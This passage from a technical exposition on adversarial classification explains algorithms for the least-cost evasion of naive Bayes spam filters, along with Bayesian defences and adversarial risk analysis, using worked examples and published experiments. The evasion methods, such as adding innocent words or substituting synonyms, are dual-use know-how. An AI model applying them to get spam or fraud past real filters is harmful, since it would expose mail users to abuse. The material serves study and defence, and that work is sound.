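However, this hardness is relatively mild. Bentz and Le Bodic (2016), in *A note on "Approximation schemes for a subclass of subset selection problems"*, describe both versions of the knapsack problem as weakly NP-hard, which means the difficulty comes from numbers with many digits. If the gains are small whole numbers, an exact solution is quick to compute even with thousands of words.

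### The dynamic program

Dalvi and colleagues therefore convert the gap and the gains into whole numbers of some small unit, such as 0.1. Their algorithm, FindMCC(i, w), returns the lowest cost of reducing the log-odds by w units using only the first i features, together with the changes that achieve it. It has five steps:

1. If w is zero or less, the message already passes. Return a cost of 0 and an empty list of changes.
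2. Otherwise, if i is 0, no features remain. Return an infinite cost.
3. Otherwise, go through the values v that feature i could take, skipping any that would raise the log-odds. The current value is one of the options, with no cost and no gain, so the algorithm also considers leaving the feature alone.
4. For each v, call FindMCC(i − 1, w − gᵢᵥ) to find the lowest cost of closing the rest of the gap with the remaining features, and add the cost of v.
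5. Return the lowest total and its list of changes.

In one line, steps 3 to 5 compute

FindMCC(i, w) = minᵥ [Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) + FindMCC(i − 1, w − gᵢᵥ)].

The order of the first two steps matters, because the change that closes the gap may be to the last available feature.

In units of 0.1, the gap for the "free" message rounds up to 29, and the gains round down to 21 for "meeting", 17 for "agenda" and 13 for "invoice". With the words numbered 1, 2 and 3 in that order, the first call is FindMCC(3, 29), which decides about "invoice" and calls the algorithm again for the other two words.

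| Call | Word considered | Cost if left out | Cost if added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 29) | invoice | 5, from (2, 29) | 2 + 2, from (2, 16) | 4 |
| (2, 29) | agenda | ∞, from (1, 29) | 2 + 3, from (1, 12) | 5 |
| (2, 16) | agenda | 3, from (1, 16) | 2 + 0, from (1, −1) | 2 |
| (1, 29) | meeting | ∞ | ∞, since 8 units remain | ∞ |
| (1, 16) | meeting | ∞ | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 12) | meeting | ∞ | 3 | 3 |

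If the spammer adds "invoice", 16 units remain, and adding "agenda" covers them at a cost of 2. The total cost is 4, the same minimum as with the full list of eight messages.

This example is too small to show the benefit of the method. With many words, different choices often leave the same number of units to close, and FindMCC stores each result to avoid repeating calculations. If W is the rounded gap, there are at most W positive values of w for each feature. Each calculation for feature i tries |Xᵢ| values, where Xᵢ is the set of values the feature can take, so the total work is at most proportional to W × Σ|Xᵢ|. For the 23,000-word dictionary in Lowd and Meek's experiment and a gap of 500 units, that is about 23 million steps. Checking every combination of words would take 2²³⁰⁰⁰ steps.

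Dalvi and colleagues call this running time pseudo-linear. It is proportional to both the number of feature values and W, so using a unit one-tenth the size multiplies the running time by ten. The running times of newer knapsack algorithms depend less on the size of the gap. *Covering and packing mixed-integer linear programs with a fixed number of constraints* (2025) describes a randomised algorithm by He and Xu as the state of the art. For n items, its running time grows with n^(3/2) times the largest item weight or the largest item value, whichever is smaller.

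### What rounding does to the answer

FindMCC exactly solves the rounded problem, which may differ from the original. Dalvi and colleagues do not specify which way to round. Rounding the gap up and the gains down, as above, guarantees that every evasion the algorithm finds works. But the algorithm can miss an evasion that only just passes, so the cost it returns may be too high. For example, if we round to units of 1 instead of 0.1, the gap becomes 3 and the gains 2, 1 and 1. "Agenda" and "invoice" then appear to fall one unit short, and the algorithm returns a pair that costs 5.

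Rounding the gap down and the gains up has the opposite effect. In units of 1, the gap is 2 and the gains are 3, 2 and 2, so "agenda" alone seems to be enough, at a cost of 2, but the real filter would block that message. The true minimum always lies between the two results, here 2 and 5. In units of 0.1, both ways of rounding give 4, so the minimum is 4.

A unit is small enough that the algorithm cannot miss an evasion of k changes if the evasion passes the threshold by at least k + 1 units, because the cautious rounding takes less than one unit from the gain of each change and adds less than one unit to the gap. Two changes therefore need a margin of three units. "Agenda" and "invoice" together pass the threshold by 0.33, so a unit of 0.1 is small enough. Dalvi and colleagues say that the method can reach any desired precision, which is true except when the best evasion lands exactly on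 the threshold.

A small rounding error in the log-odds can cause a large error in cost if the next-best word has a high cost. Bentz and Le Bodic avoid this by rounding the costs and leaving the constraint exact. Every solution then evades the classifier, and they prove that its cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any positive ε the user chooses. The running time for n items grows as n³/ε, compared with n⁵/ε for an earlier general method. The four-word filter's costs are already small whole numbers, so a table organised by cost needs no rounding. The largest possible fall in the log-odds is 1.79 for a cost of 2, 2.20 for a cost of 3 and 3.18 for a cost of 4, so 4 is the lowest cost that covers the gap of 2.85.

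### Two ways to skip work

Some messages are so suspicious that no worthwhile disguise exists, and Dalvi and colleagues' Lemma 4.1 identifies many of them without a search. If

the largest value of gᵢᵥ / Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) < gap / evasion value,

the spammer leaves the message unchanged. The left side is the most that one unit of cost can lower the log-odds. Multiplying it by the evasion value gives an upper limit on what the whole budget can achieve, and if that is less than the gap, evasion does not pay.

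In the four-word filter, the best ratio is 0.90, for "agenda". With an evasion value of 3, the spammer could lower the log-odds by at most 2.69, which is less than the required 2.85, so the lemma rules out an evasion. With an evasion value of 3.5, the limit rises to 3.14 and the lemma no longer rules one out, although the actual minimum cost of 4 is still too high. The lemma's limit is loose because it assumes the spammer can keep lowering the log-odds at the rate for "agenda" indefinitely. The fractional bound of 3.44 is tighter because it counts each word only once.

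The other shortcut helps when many changes have the same cost. If two new values for the same feature cost the same, only the one with the larger gain can be useful. Dalvi and colleagues then sort the remaining changes at each cost by gain and keep just enough of them, starting with the largest gain, to close the gap. The inequalities printed in their paper for this last step are reversed, but the intention is clear.

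This shortcut is safe when each word is either present or absent. An evasion that used a discarded word could replace it with an unused retained word with the same cost and at least as much gain. If the evasion already used every retained word at that cost, the discarded word would be unnecessary.

The shortcut can change the optimum when features have several possible values, although Dalvi and colleagues say it never does. Suppose the gap is 12 units, and features A and B each offer a gain of 5 for a cost of 1 or a gain of 6 for a cost of 10. Feature C has one option, a gain of 5 for a cost of 10. The least-cost evasion combines the cost-1 changes to A and B with the change to C, for a total cost of 12. But among the changes that cost 10, those to A and B already close the gap, so the shortcut discards C, and the best remaining solution costs 20.

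### Constraints that link features

FindMCC relies on each feature changing independently, because its stored result for the first i features is correct only if choices for later features do not restrict those earlier features. A rule such as "a borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts" breaks this condition. An analyst can instead add the rule to the integer program as a constraint and use a general-purpose solver.

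Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, solved the same problem to tell rejected loan applicants which changes would get them approved. Their program is almost the same as Dalvi and colleagues', with one binary variable for each possible new value of a feature and no variables for features that cannot change. On credit models with between 10 and 26 features, a commercial solver found a provably optimal answer, or proved that none existed, in less than 0.1 seconds. Each feature's cost can follow any curve, because the program only uses the cost of each possible value. The user can find alternatives to the optimum by excluding the combination of features just found and solving again.

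The same calculation can be used to compare classifiers. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on data about 30,000 credit card customers, varying a penalty that makes a model rely on fewer features. They measured cost as the largest share of the population that an applicant would have to overtake on any one feature. Increasing the penalty had little effect on the error rate, but it raised the median cost of getting approved from 0.20 to 0.39 and left more people with no way to get approved. Ustun and colleagues regard this as a harm to applicants, but a lender worried about manipulation might welcome it, since the program is the same for honest and dishonest applicants.

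### When the problem is easy

If features are binary and every change costs the same, a greedy method that makes the changes with the largest gains first finds the exact minimum. The top k changes lower the log-odds at least as much as any other k changes, so if they fail to flip the answer, every other set of k will fail too. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use this argument to show that the minimum number of changes needed to flip a linear classifier's answer can be computed quickly. They prove that the same question is NP-complete for neural networks. Lowd and Meek used the greedy method to compute the true minimum in their spam experiment, where every word change cost 1.

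When changes differ in cost, greedily choosing the one that lowers the score most per unit of cost can be far from optimal. Suppose a message's score needs to fall by one more unit. A paragraph would lower it by 1,000 units at a cost of 200, and a word would lower it by one unit at a cost of 1. The paragraph has the better ratio, so a greedy spammer chooses it and incurs a cost of 200 instead of 1. Bentz and Le Bodic cite a method that takes roughly n² steps and finds a solution costing at most twice the minimum.

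The problem is also easy when features can change by any amount and the cost is proportional to the change. Lowd and Meek show that, as in the earlier example of the bot operator's likes, the adversary needs to change only the feature with the largest ratio of weight in the score to cost. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule for applicants who raise their qualifications to win approval. In their model, an applicant makes the change exactly when the gap is no larger than the benefit of approval multiplied by the largest such ratio. This is the comparison in Lemma 4.1, but with continuous features it determines both when an applicant will make the change and when they won't.

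The rule works only if the best feature can change enough. The bot operator bought 2,800 likes for $28 to remove 84 points from an account's suspicion score. If only 2,000 likes are available, those likes remove 60 points for $20, and six months of account age remove the other 24 for $12. The operator uses up the best feature before moving to the next best, as in the fractional version of the four-word problem. The spammer's problem is hard because it allows only whole numbers.

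### The 2004 attacks on naive Bayes

Dalvi and colleagues tested their attacks on Ling-Spam, which contains 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. They divided the messages into ten parts and tested the filter on each part after training it on the other nine. With an evasion value of 20 and the three cost models described earlier, the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. The table shows how many spam messages the ordinary filter missed under each of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail.

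| Attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Added words, equal costs | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Added words, cost by length | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 413 | 414 |

A higher penalty makes the filter block fewer messages, so it misses more ordinary spam. Under attack, the penalty hardly matters. Even at the lowest penalty, where the spammer must change a message's score the most, 20 words were enough to disguise every message. When cost depended on length, the filter still caught four messages because the spammer found no disguise for them within 200 characters. Synonyms were less effective because most words have few of them, and the substitutes may be just as suspicious. Throughout, the filter wrongly blocked only one or two legitimate messages, so an operator who watched only for complaints about lost mail would not have noticed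 that spam was getting through.

The problem's NP-hardness did not protect the filter in practice, because the attacks were quick to compute even on the computers of 2004. With equal costs, the greedy method took less than 5 milliseconds per email, and the synonym attack was just as fast because there were few options to search. When cost depended on word length, the spammer needed a larger search, which took about 500 milliseconds on average and longer for messages with log-odds above 50.

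An adversary-aware version of the filter recovered most of the losses on the same data. Ling-Spam may also have been easy to attack. All its legitimate mail came from one linguistics mailing list, so the spammer could probably add specialist terms that were unusually strong signs of legitimate mail. On a second collection, with 789 spam and 642 legitimate messages, the attacks made the ordinary filter's errors outweigh its correct decisions.

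According to Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, adding innocent words later became the main attack studied against spam filters. They cite another experiment by Lowd and Meek, in which adding a fairly small number of easily identified words got about half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters. Hotoğlu and colleagues attacked six deep-learning filters. The integer program does not apply to these filters because their scores are not sums of separate contributions from each word, so the researchers chose which words to change by ranking them by estimated influence.

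## How a defender who knows the adversary's plan updates its belief

The ordinary four-word filter delivers a message that contains "free", "agenda" and "invoice". But a spammer who starts with "free" and disguises it at the lowest cost produces the same message, so a defender who expects disguises should be less confident that it is legitimate. Dalvi and colleagues calculate how much less confident a defender should be if they can predict every change the spammer will make.

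### The update

A(x) is the message that the spammer sends in place of x. If the classifier would flag x and evading it is worth the cost, A(x) is the least-cost evasion. Otherwise, A(x) is x itself.

To judge an observed message x′, Bayes's rule needs the shares of malicious and innocent mail, and the probability of x′ within each class. Disguises change only one of these numbers. They don't affect how much of the mail is spam, and the model assumes that innocent senders never alter their messages to suit the filter. But the probability that a malicious message arrives as x′, which we can call Q(x′), now includes all the spam that the spammer turns into x′:

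Q(x′) = Σ P(x | malicious), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would not modify it. The probabilities in the sum still come from naive Bayes, trained on unmodified mail.

The filter then picks the action with the higher expected utility. Writing U(action, class) for the defender's utility, it blocks x′ if

P(malicious) · Q(x′) · [U(block, malicious) − U(deliver, malicious)]

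is greater than

P(innocent) · P(x′ | innocent) · [U(deliver, innocent) − U(block, innocent)].

This rule follows from the general formula for expected utility early in Dalvi and colleagues' paper. Their printed algorithm, apparently by mistake, calculates the utility of blocking with the penalty for delivering spam instead of the penalty for blocking innocent mail. A filter that copied the algorithm literally would block at odds of 1 to 1 under all three of the 2004 penalties, instead of 5.5, 50.5 or 500.5 to 1.

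In the four-word filter, the classes are equally common and the two errors are equally bad, so the defender blocks x′ when Q(x′) exceeds P(x′ | innocent).

### The message "free, agenda, invoice"

Four original messages lead to this one.

| Original message | Words added | Cost | Probability in malicious mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | agenda, invoice | 4 | 0.5184 |
| free, invoice | agenda | 2 | 0.1296 |
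| free, agenda | invoice | 2 | 0.0576 |
| free, agenda, invoice | none | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Total | | | 0.7200 |

The ordinary filter uses only the last original, so it compares 0.0144 with 0.02, the probability of the message in innocent mail, and calculates a 42 per cent chance that the message is malicious. The adversary-aware filter compares 0.72 with 0.02, calculates a 97 per cent chance, and blocks the message.

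The total of 0.72 is the share of spam that contains "free" but not "meeting", and all of it now arrives in the same form. The disguise gets past the ordinary filter because little spam used to take that form. Once most spammers adopt it, 72 per cent of spam takes that form, compared with only 2 per cent of innocent mail.

### Messages that become less suspicious

The update can also lower the defender's belief that an email is spam. A spammer whose message contains only "free" can disguise it at a cost of 4 and gain 6, so under the model no spammer sends it unaltered. An email that arrives with only "free" must therefore be innocent. The table shows how the verdict changes for five messages.

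| Message | P(x′ given malicious) | Q(x′) | P(x′ given innocent) | Ordinary filter | Aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 0.5184 | 0 | 0.03 | blocks | delivers |
| free, agenda | 0.0576 | 0 | 0.02 | blocks | delivers |
| free, invoice | 0.1296 | 0 | 0.03 | blocks | delivers |
| free, agenda, invoice | 0.0144 | 0.72 | 0.02 | delivers | blocks |
| all four words | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.02 | delivers | delivers |

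A defender who expects spammers to avoid suspicious-looking messages can raise fewer false alarms about innocent senders who happen to write them. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2019) gives the same explanation for its experimental results, in which simulated spammers could add up to two words. Its filter, which also allows for some doubt about the spammer, cut the false-alarm rate from 28.3 to 13.2 per cent on the Enron-Spam collection and from 6.6 to 3.7 per cent on Spambase. On Ling-Spam the rate fell only from 4.0 to 3.9 per cent, so the size of the benefit depends on the mail.

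We can add up the effect over all sixteen messages that the four-word filter can distinguish. "Agenda" and "invoice" cost the same and sometimes either is enough, so we assume that the spammer adds "agenda" in those cases.

| Filter | Spammers | Spam blocked | Innocent mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | send messages unaltered | 89.3% | 23% |
| Ordinary | use least-cost disguises | 0% | 23% |
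| Aware | use least-cost disguises | 92.8% | 12% |
| Aware | send messages unaltered | 3.5% | 12% |

The aware filter does better on both counts against the spammers it was designed for than the ordinary filter does against undisguised spam. But if the spammers stop disguising their messages, the aware filter delivers nearly everything they send, as the last row shows, including the plain "free" message that any ordinary filter would catch. It delivers that message only because its model implies that no spammer sends it unaltered. If spammers left even 6 per cent of their "free" messages unaltered, blocking would be the right decision.

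The false alarms also affect different senders. The 12 per cent of innocent mail that contains none of the four words has odds of 1.08 to 1, so the ordinary filter narrowly blocks it, while the aware filter lets it through. But the aware filter blocks the 8 per cent of innocent mail that contains "agenda" and none of the other three words, which the ordinary filter let through.

### Finding the originals without trying every message

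The sum is easy to compute with four words. But a spammer could have added any subset of the words in an observed message, so a 100-word message has more than 10³⁰ possible originals, too many to find the least-cost evasion of each. Dalvi and colleagues narrow the search in two steps.

Their Lemma 5.1 says that if x′ is the least-cost evasion of some message, undoing any single change must make the filter block it again. Otherwise the spammer could have skipped that change and saved its cost. If the spammer changed feature i from v to x′ᵢ, then

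gap(x′) + LO(v) − LO(x′ᵢ) > 0,

where LO is a value's contribution to the log-odds. For the message "free, agenda, invoice", the gap is −0.33. Removing "agenda" raises the log-odds by 1.79 and removing "invoice" raises them by 1.39, so the spammer could have added either word.

The message with all four words has a gap of −2.53. Removing "meeting", its strongest innocent word, raises the log-odds by only 2.20, so the filter would still deliver the message. A minimum-cost adversary would therefore not have added any of these words, so Q(x′) equals P(x′ | malicious) and the classification does not change. The lemma covers any message this far below the threshold, and only messages near it need more work.

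This test is necessary but not sufficient. The filter would block the message "free, meeting, agenda" if it lacked "meeting", so the lemma does not rule out that the spammer added that word. But a spammer starting from "free, agenda" would have added "invoice" at a cost of 2 instead of "meeting" at a cost of 3. The filter therefore has to run FindMCC on each message that the lemma does not rule out, to check that its least-cost evasion is x′ and costs less than the evasion value.

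Theorem 5.2 is the result described earlier about partly finished disguises. If x′ is the least-cost evasion of x, it is also the least-cost evasion of any message z in which the spammer has already made some of the changes that turn x into x′. If costs are additive and obey the triangle inequality, any lower-cost evasion of z would also give a lower-cost evasion of x. Changing z into x′ also costs less than changing x into x′, so if the full change was worthwhile for the spammer, the remaining changes are too.

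By the theorem, if removing "meeting" alone from x′ does not give an original of x′, then every original of x′ contains "meeting", whatever else the spammer might have added. The filter therefore needs at most 100 single-word checks to find which words in a 100-word message could have been added. Every altered original is x′ with some combination of those words removed.

The proof of the theorem has a gap that Dalvi and colleagues do not discuss. The proof rules out a less costly way to finish a disguise, but not one that costs the same. Such ties occur even in the four-word filter, where a spammer can disguise "free, meeting" by adding either "agenda" or "invoice", each at a cost of 2. If the spammer breaks ties differently from one message to the next, a partly finished disguise can become a different message from the one the theorem predicts. Breaking ties with a fixed ranking of the words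 repairs the proof. Between two sets of additions with the same cost, the spammer picks the set containing the highest-ranked word that is not in both. Words in both sets don't affect this choice, so it stays the same when the spammer has already added some of them.

The defender also has to know the ranking the adversary uses to break ties. The message "free, meeting, agenda" has a 76 per cent chance of being malicious if ties go to "agenda", but a 24 per cent chance if they go to "invoice".

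### Bounds on the sum

Even after these checks, many combinations may remain. Theorem 5.4 gives limits that often settle the verdict without examining them. For each word i that passed the single-word check, let pᵢ be the probability, in malicious mail, of x′ with that word removed. Let p be P(x′ | malicious), and let S be the part of Q(x′) that comes from altered originals. Then

Σ pᵢ ≤ S ≤ p × [Π (1 + pᵢ/p) − 1].

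The lower bound counts only the originals that differ from x′ by one word, which the filter has already confirmed. The upper bound assumes that originals differing from x′ by any combination of those words also lead to x′. It is a product because, in naive Bayes, removing a word multiplies a message's probability by the same ratio whatever other words are present. For features with more than two values, each factor sums over the values that passed.

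The upper bound in the printed theorem is missing the factor p. The inequality still holds without it, since p is at most 1, but the bound is useless. In the example, the two ratios are 0.1296/0.0144 = 9 and 0.0576/0.0144 = 4, so the printed upper bound on a probability is 10 × 5 − 1 = 49. Multiplying by p = 0.0144 gives 0.7056, which is exactly the total probability of the three altered originals.

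The lower bound is 0.1296 + 0.0576 = 0.1872. Adding the 0.0144 for x′ gives 0.2016, about ten times the 0.02 for innocent mail, so the filter can block the message without evaluating the original "free". If the evasion value were 3 instead of 6, the lower bound would be exact, because a spammer would still finish a partial disguise at a cost of 2 but would not disguise "free" from scratch at a cost of 4.

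A filter can block x′ if the lower bound is high enough to justify blocking, and deliver x′ if even the upper bound is too low. Otherwise, it has to check the combinations. Dalvi and colleagues report that using the lower bound alone worked well in their experiments. With this shortcut, the filter can miss spam that the full sum would catch, but it cannot produce extra false alarms, because the lower bound never overstates Q(x′).

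### Classifiers that do not model the inputs

Naive Bayes supplies P(x | malicious) for every message. Many classifiers, including most neural networks, supply only P(malicious | x), which gives the defender nothing to add up. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, instead average the classifier's output over the possible originals:

P(malicious | x′) = Σ P(malicious | x) · P(x | x′).

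Here P(x | x′) is the probability that the original was x, given that x′ arrived. Estimating it still requires a separate model of how common each input is. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) generalizes this by modeling the adversary as a random "channel" that turns x into x′. If the defender knows a spammer's plan, the channel's probabilities are all 0 or 1.

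For spam, the average is too low. When "free, agenda, invoice" arrives, there is a 70 per cent chance that the original was "free". The formula uses that original's ordinary 95 per cent probability of being malicious, and gives an overall probability of 88 per cent instead of 97. But only spammers alter messages, so if the original was "free", the message is certainly malicious. Using a probability of 1 for every altered original gives the correct 97 per cent.

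Arce and colleagues state that the formula assumes the label depends only on the original input, and that the change made to the input gives no further information about the label. This assumption fits an adversary who alters inputs of every class, as in many tests of image classifiers. In fraud and spam detection, however, an alteration is strong evidence that the input is malicious.

### The adversary-aware filter on Ling-Spam

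In the 2004 experiments, the update recovered most of the performance lost to the attacks. The table shows the results for 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, with the false-alarm penalty set to 10.

| Attack | Spam missed, ordinary | Spam missed, aware | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – | 2 | – |
| Added words, equal costs | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
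| Added words, cost by length | 477 | 94 | 2 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

Under the attack with equal costs, the aware filter missed 93 spam messages, one fewer than the ordinary filter had missed before any attack. At the higher penalties it missed 123 and 164, again one fewer each time. The aware filter therefore seems to have caught nearly every disguised message. The spam it missed probably looked innocent from the start, so the spammer had no need to change it.

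Synonym substitutions were harder for the filter to counter than added words. Spammers who add words all choose from the same few that most strongly indicate legitimate mail, so their altered messages resemble one another. The available synonyms depend on the message, which may be why substitutions left the filter with less evidence of tampering.

The aware filter's only false alarm was the one in the table. The drop from 2 to 0 is weak evidence by itself because the counts are so small, but it greatly affects the defender's utility when each false alarm counts as much as 1,000 missed spam messages. At that penalty, the counts under the equal-cost attack imply an average utility per message of 0.32 for the ordinary filter and 0.89 for the aware one, where 1 is perfect. At a penalty of 10, the figures are 0.66 and 0.94. The extra computation took less than 5 milliseconds per email because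 few messages had originals worth checking.

Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on their second collection of emails, leaving out the proportions of spam and legitimate email because these differed between the collections. The results were only marginally worse than when the filters were trained on the second collection. This suggests that the filters have some tolerance for ordinary differences between mailboxes.

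However, the simulated spammer in these experiments did exactly what the filter assumed, with the same costs and the same evasion value. The experiments therefore measured how much the update recovers when the forecast is right, but did not test wrong forecasts.

### What the defender has to assume

The update requires training data that the adversary has not tampered with. Dalvi and colleagues assume this is true of the messages used to train the first filter, so that P(x | malicious) describes spam before any disguise. A filter that retrains on incoming mail quickly violates this assumption. In the four-word example, "agenda" appears in 10 per cent of the original spam and in 94 per cent of the disguised spam. A filter trained on the disguised messages would treat "agenda" as a sign of spam, and its sum over originals would use the wrong probabilities.

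Both sides must also know all of each other's parameters. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice but think each side can usually make a rough guess. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2020) explains that the defender has to know the adversary's utilities, but an adversary who can observe the defender's decision does not need to know the defender's. For example, a spammer can test a filter with trial messages, but the filter's designer has no comparable way to find out what the spammer earns.

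The aware filter can fail if its designer's rough guess overstates what the spammer gains from evasion. Suppose the designer puts the evasion value at 6 when it is really 3. Disguising "free" costs 4, so the spammer sends the message unaltered, and the filter delivers it because, at the assumed value, no spammer would leave the word undisguised. Naveiro and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulations. A filter that assumed exact values for the spammer's estimates of the chance of being caught lost accuracy as the real estimates moved away from the assumed ones. A filter that allowed for uncertainty about those estimates was less affected.

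Finally, the update assumes that the spammer plans against the ordinary filter, not the aware one. This can hold only until the spammer notices the change. The update is the defender's best reply to one particular plan, but it gives the spammer a reason to abandon that plan, because the aware filter would deliver a "free" message even without the disguise that had cost the spammer 4.

A defender could guard against both possibilities by blocking every message that either filter would block. In the four-word example, this catches 92.8 per cent of spam whether the spammers use the predicted disguises or none. But it blocks 35 per cent of innocent mail, more than either filter does alone, because the defender no longer uses the inference that made the plain "free" message look safe.

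## How the update changes when the adversary's plan is uncertain

The aware filter delivers the plain "free" message because its designer is certain that no spammer would send it undisguised. To relax that assumption, suppose that a share q of spammers never adapt and send every message as it is, while the rest use the least-cost disguise. The probability that a malicious message arrives as x′ is then

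q · P(x′ | malicious) + (1 − q) · Q(x′),

where Q(x′) is the sum over originals from the certain update.

The plain "free" message makes up 51.84 per cent of undisguised spam, none of the disguised spam and 3 per cent of innocent mail. The filter should therefore block it once q, the share of spammers who do not adapt, exceeds 0.03/0.5184, or about 5.8 per cent. The message "free, agenda, invoice" makes up 1.44 per cent of undisguised spam, 72 per cent of disguised spam and 2 per cent of innocent mail, so the filter should block it if more than about 0.8 per cent of spammers adapt. For any q between about 5.8 and 99.2 per cent, the filter should block both messages. The ordinary filter and the aware filter that is certain every spammer adapts each let one of them through.

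The designer therefore doesn't need a good estimate of q. The table shows how filters built using four different values of q perform if all spammers adapt, or if none do.

| Assumed share not adapting | Spam blocked if all adapt | Spam blocked if none adapt | Innocent mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (certain update) | 92.8% | 3.5% | 12% |
| 10% | 92.8% | 55.4% | 15% |
| 50% | 78.4% | 72.6% | 12% |
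| 100% (ordinary filter) | 0% | 89.3% | 23% |

Allowing for 10 per cent of spammers not to adapt means losing 3 per cent of innocent mail, but it removes the worst of the update's fragility. If the designer assumes that half of spammers will adapt, the filter blocks no more innocent mail than it does under the update that treats adaptation as certain, and it catches more than 70 per cent of spam whether or not spammers adapt.

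### Adversarial risk analysis

A single share q treats all messages alike, but whether a disguise pays depends on the message. Suppose the designer thinks that the evasion value could be anything from 3 to 7, with all values equally likely. Disguising "free" costs 4, so it pays with probability 0.75. Completing "free, invoice" or "free, agenda" costs 2 and always pays. The probability that a malicious message arrives as "free, agenda, invoice" is then

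0.75 × 0.5184 + 0.1296 + 0.0576 + 0.0144 = 0.59,

far above the 0.02 for innocent mail. The remaining quarter of the "free" messages arrive unaltered, with a probability of 0.13 against 0.03, so the filter blocks those too. If the true evasion value is 3, which defeated the certain filter, this one still catches the plain message.

Naveiro and colleagues apply the same idea to many uncertain quantities at once, using adversarial risk analysis, a method for advising one side in a conflict. The method treats the opponent's decision as a random quantity and estimates its probabilities by simulating the opponent's decision problem. Game-theoretic models, by contrast, usually assume that both sides know each other's aims, and their solutions are plans that are best replies to each other.

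For each possible original x, the simulation has three steps:

1. Draw a gain from delivery, a loss from being blocked, a cost per added word, and a belief p(z) about how likely the filter is to block each version z that the spammer could send.
2. Find the version with the highest expected utility for this simulated spammer, which is p(z) · U(blocked) + [1 − p(z)] · U(delivered), where both utilities take account of the cost of the changes.
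3. Repeat many times. The share of runs in which x becomes x′ is the estimate of P(x → x′), the probability that the spammer turns x into x′.

The filter then blocks x′ if

Σ P(x → x′) · P(x | malicious) > t,

where the sum runs over all possible originals. The threshold t is P(x′ | innocent), multiplied by the ratio of innocent to malicious mail and by the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a missed spam. In the four-word filter both ratios are 1. The certain update is the special case in which every P(x → x′) is 0 or 1, as *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* points out.

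### Beliefs about beliefs

The spammer's belief about the filter is the hardest thing to specify. A spammer who expects the ordinary four-word filter adds "agenda" and "invoice" to "free". One who expects the aware filter sends "free" unchanged, because that filter delivers it. A designer who expects the second spammer should return to the ordinary filter, but that makes the disguise worthwhile again. To simulate the spammer's belief, the designer has to decide what the spammer thinks the designer expects. That depends in turn on what the spammer thinks the designer thinks the spammer believes.

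Naveiro and colleagues propose going up this ladder only as far as the designer has information and, at the last step, using a distribution that favours no particular answer. In their experiments they stop at the first step. They calculate a probability r that x′ is malicious, assuming that all spam that could become x′ does so. They then draw the spammer's belief from a beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1, centred on r and with a spread the designer chooses.

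This shortcut gives an odd result for the four-word filter. If the spammer can add any number of words, r is 0.95 for the plain "free" message and 0.97 for "free, agenda, invoice". A simulated spammer who believed exactly these figures would have no reason to use the disguise, so some would use it only because their beliefs vary around the figures. The shortcut in effect describes a spammer who already expects an aware filter. To model spammers who still plan against the ordinary filter, the designer could centre their beliefs on that filter's probabilities for the two messages, 0.95 and 0.42.

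### The cost of checking every original

Each possible original now needs its own simulation, and with n words there can be up to 2ⁿ of them. The shortcuts from the certain update don't help, because they rely on a single known plan and each simulated spammer has a different one. Limiting how many words the spammer can add greatly reduces the number of originals. With a 54-word filter, there are at most 55 originals to consider if the spammer adds at most one word, and at most 1,486 if the spammer adds at most two.

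The filter can also check a random sample of the originals. Most messages drawn from spam in general could never have become x′, so Naveiro and colleagues use a form of importance sampling that draws only from the possible originals, in proportion to how common each is in spam. They average the estimates of P(x → x′) over the sample and multiply that average by the total probability of the possible originals.

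The possible originals of "free, agenda, invoice" make up 72 per cent of spam. The sampler would draw "free" 72 per cent of the time, "free, invoice" 18 per cent, "free, agenda" 8 per cent and the unaltered message 2 per cent. With an evasion value between 3 and 7, the average of P(x → x′) is 0.82. Multiplying this by the originals' share of spam, 0.72, gives 0.59, the same as the full sum.

The sampler can stop early and block the message once its estimate exceeds the threshold by two standard deviations. On a collection of real mail with one added word, sampling half the originals reduced accuracy only from 0.919 to 0.905 and typically halved the running time. Sampling a tenth reduced accuracy to 0.841. Nearly all the extra errors were missed spam, which rose from 17.7 to 37.0 per cent, while false alarms stayed between 1.6 and 3.2 per cent. This is probably because the filter blocks a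 message only when the sample provides enough evidence against it, so it delivers more messages when the sample is small.

### Tests on spam

That collection was Spambase, which has 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and records which of 54 words each one contains. Naveiro and colleagues trained a naive Bayes filter on three quarters of the emails and let a simulated spammer add at most one word to each spam message in the rest. They repeated this with 100 random splits. The aware filter's accuracy was above 0.9, compared with 0.76 for ordinary naive Bayes on the same altered mail. As in the four-word example, it also did better than the ordinary filter did on unaltered mail.

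Without such a defence, better classifiers are not necessarily safer. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* reports experiments on Spambase in which attacks exactly reversed the ranking of four ordinary classifiers.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered mail | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.946 | 0.663 |
| Logistic regression | 0.928 | 0.681 |
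| Neural network | 0.905 | 0.764 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.891 | 0.774 |

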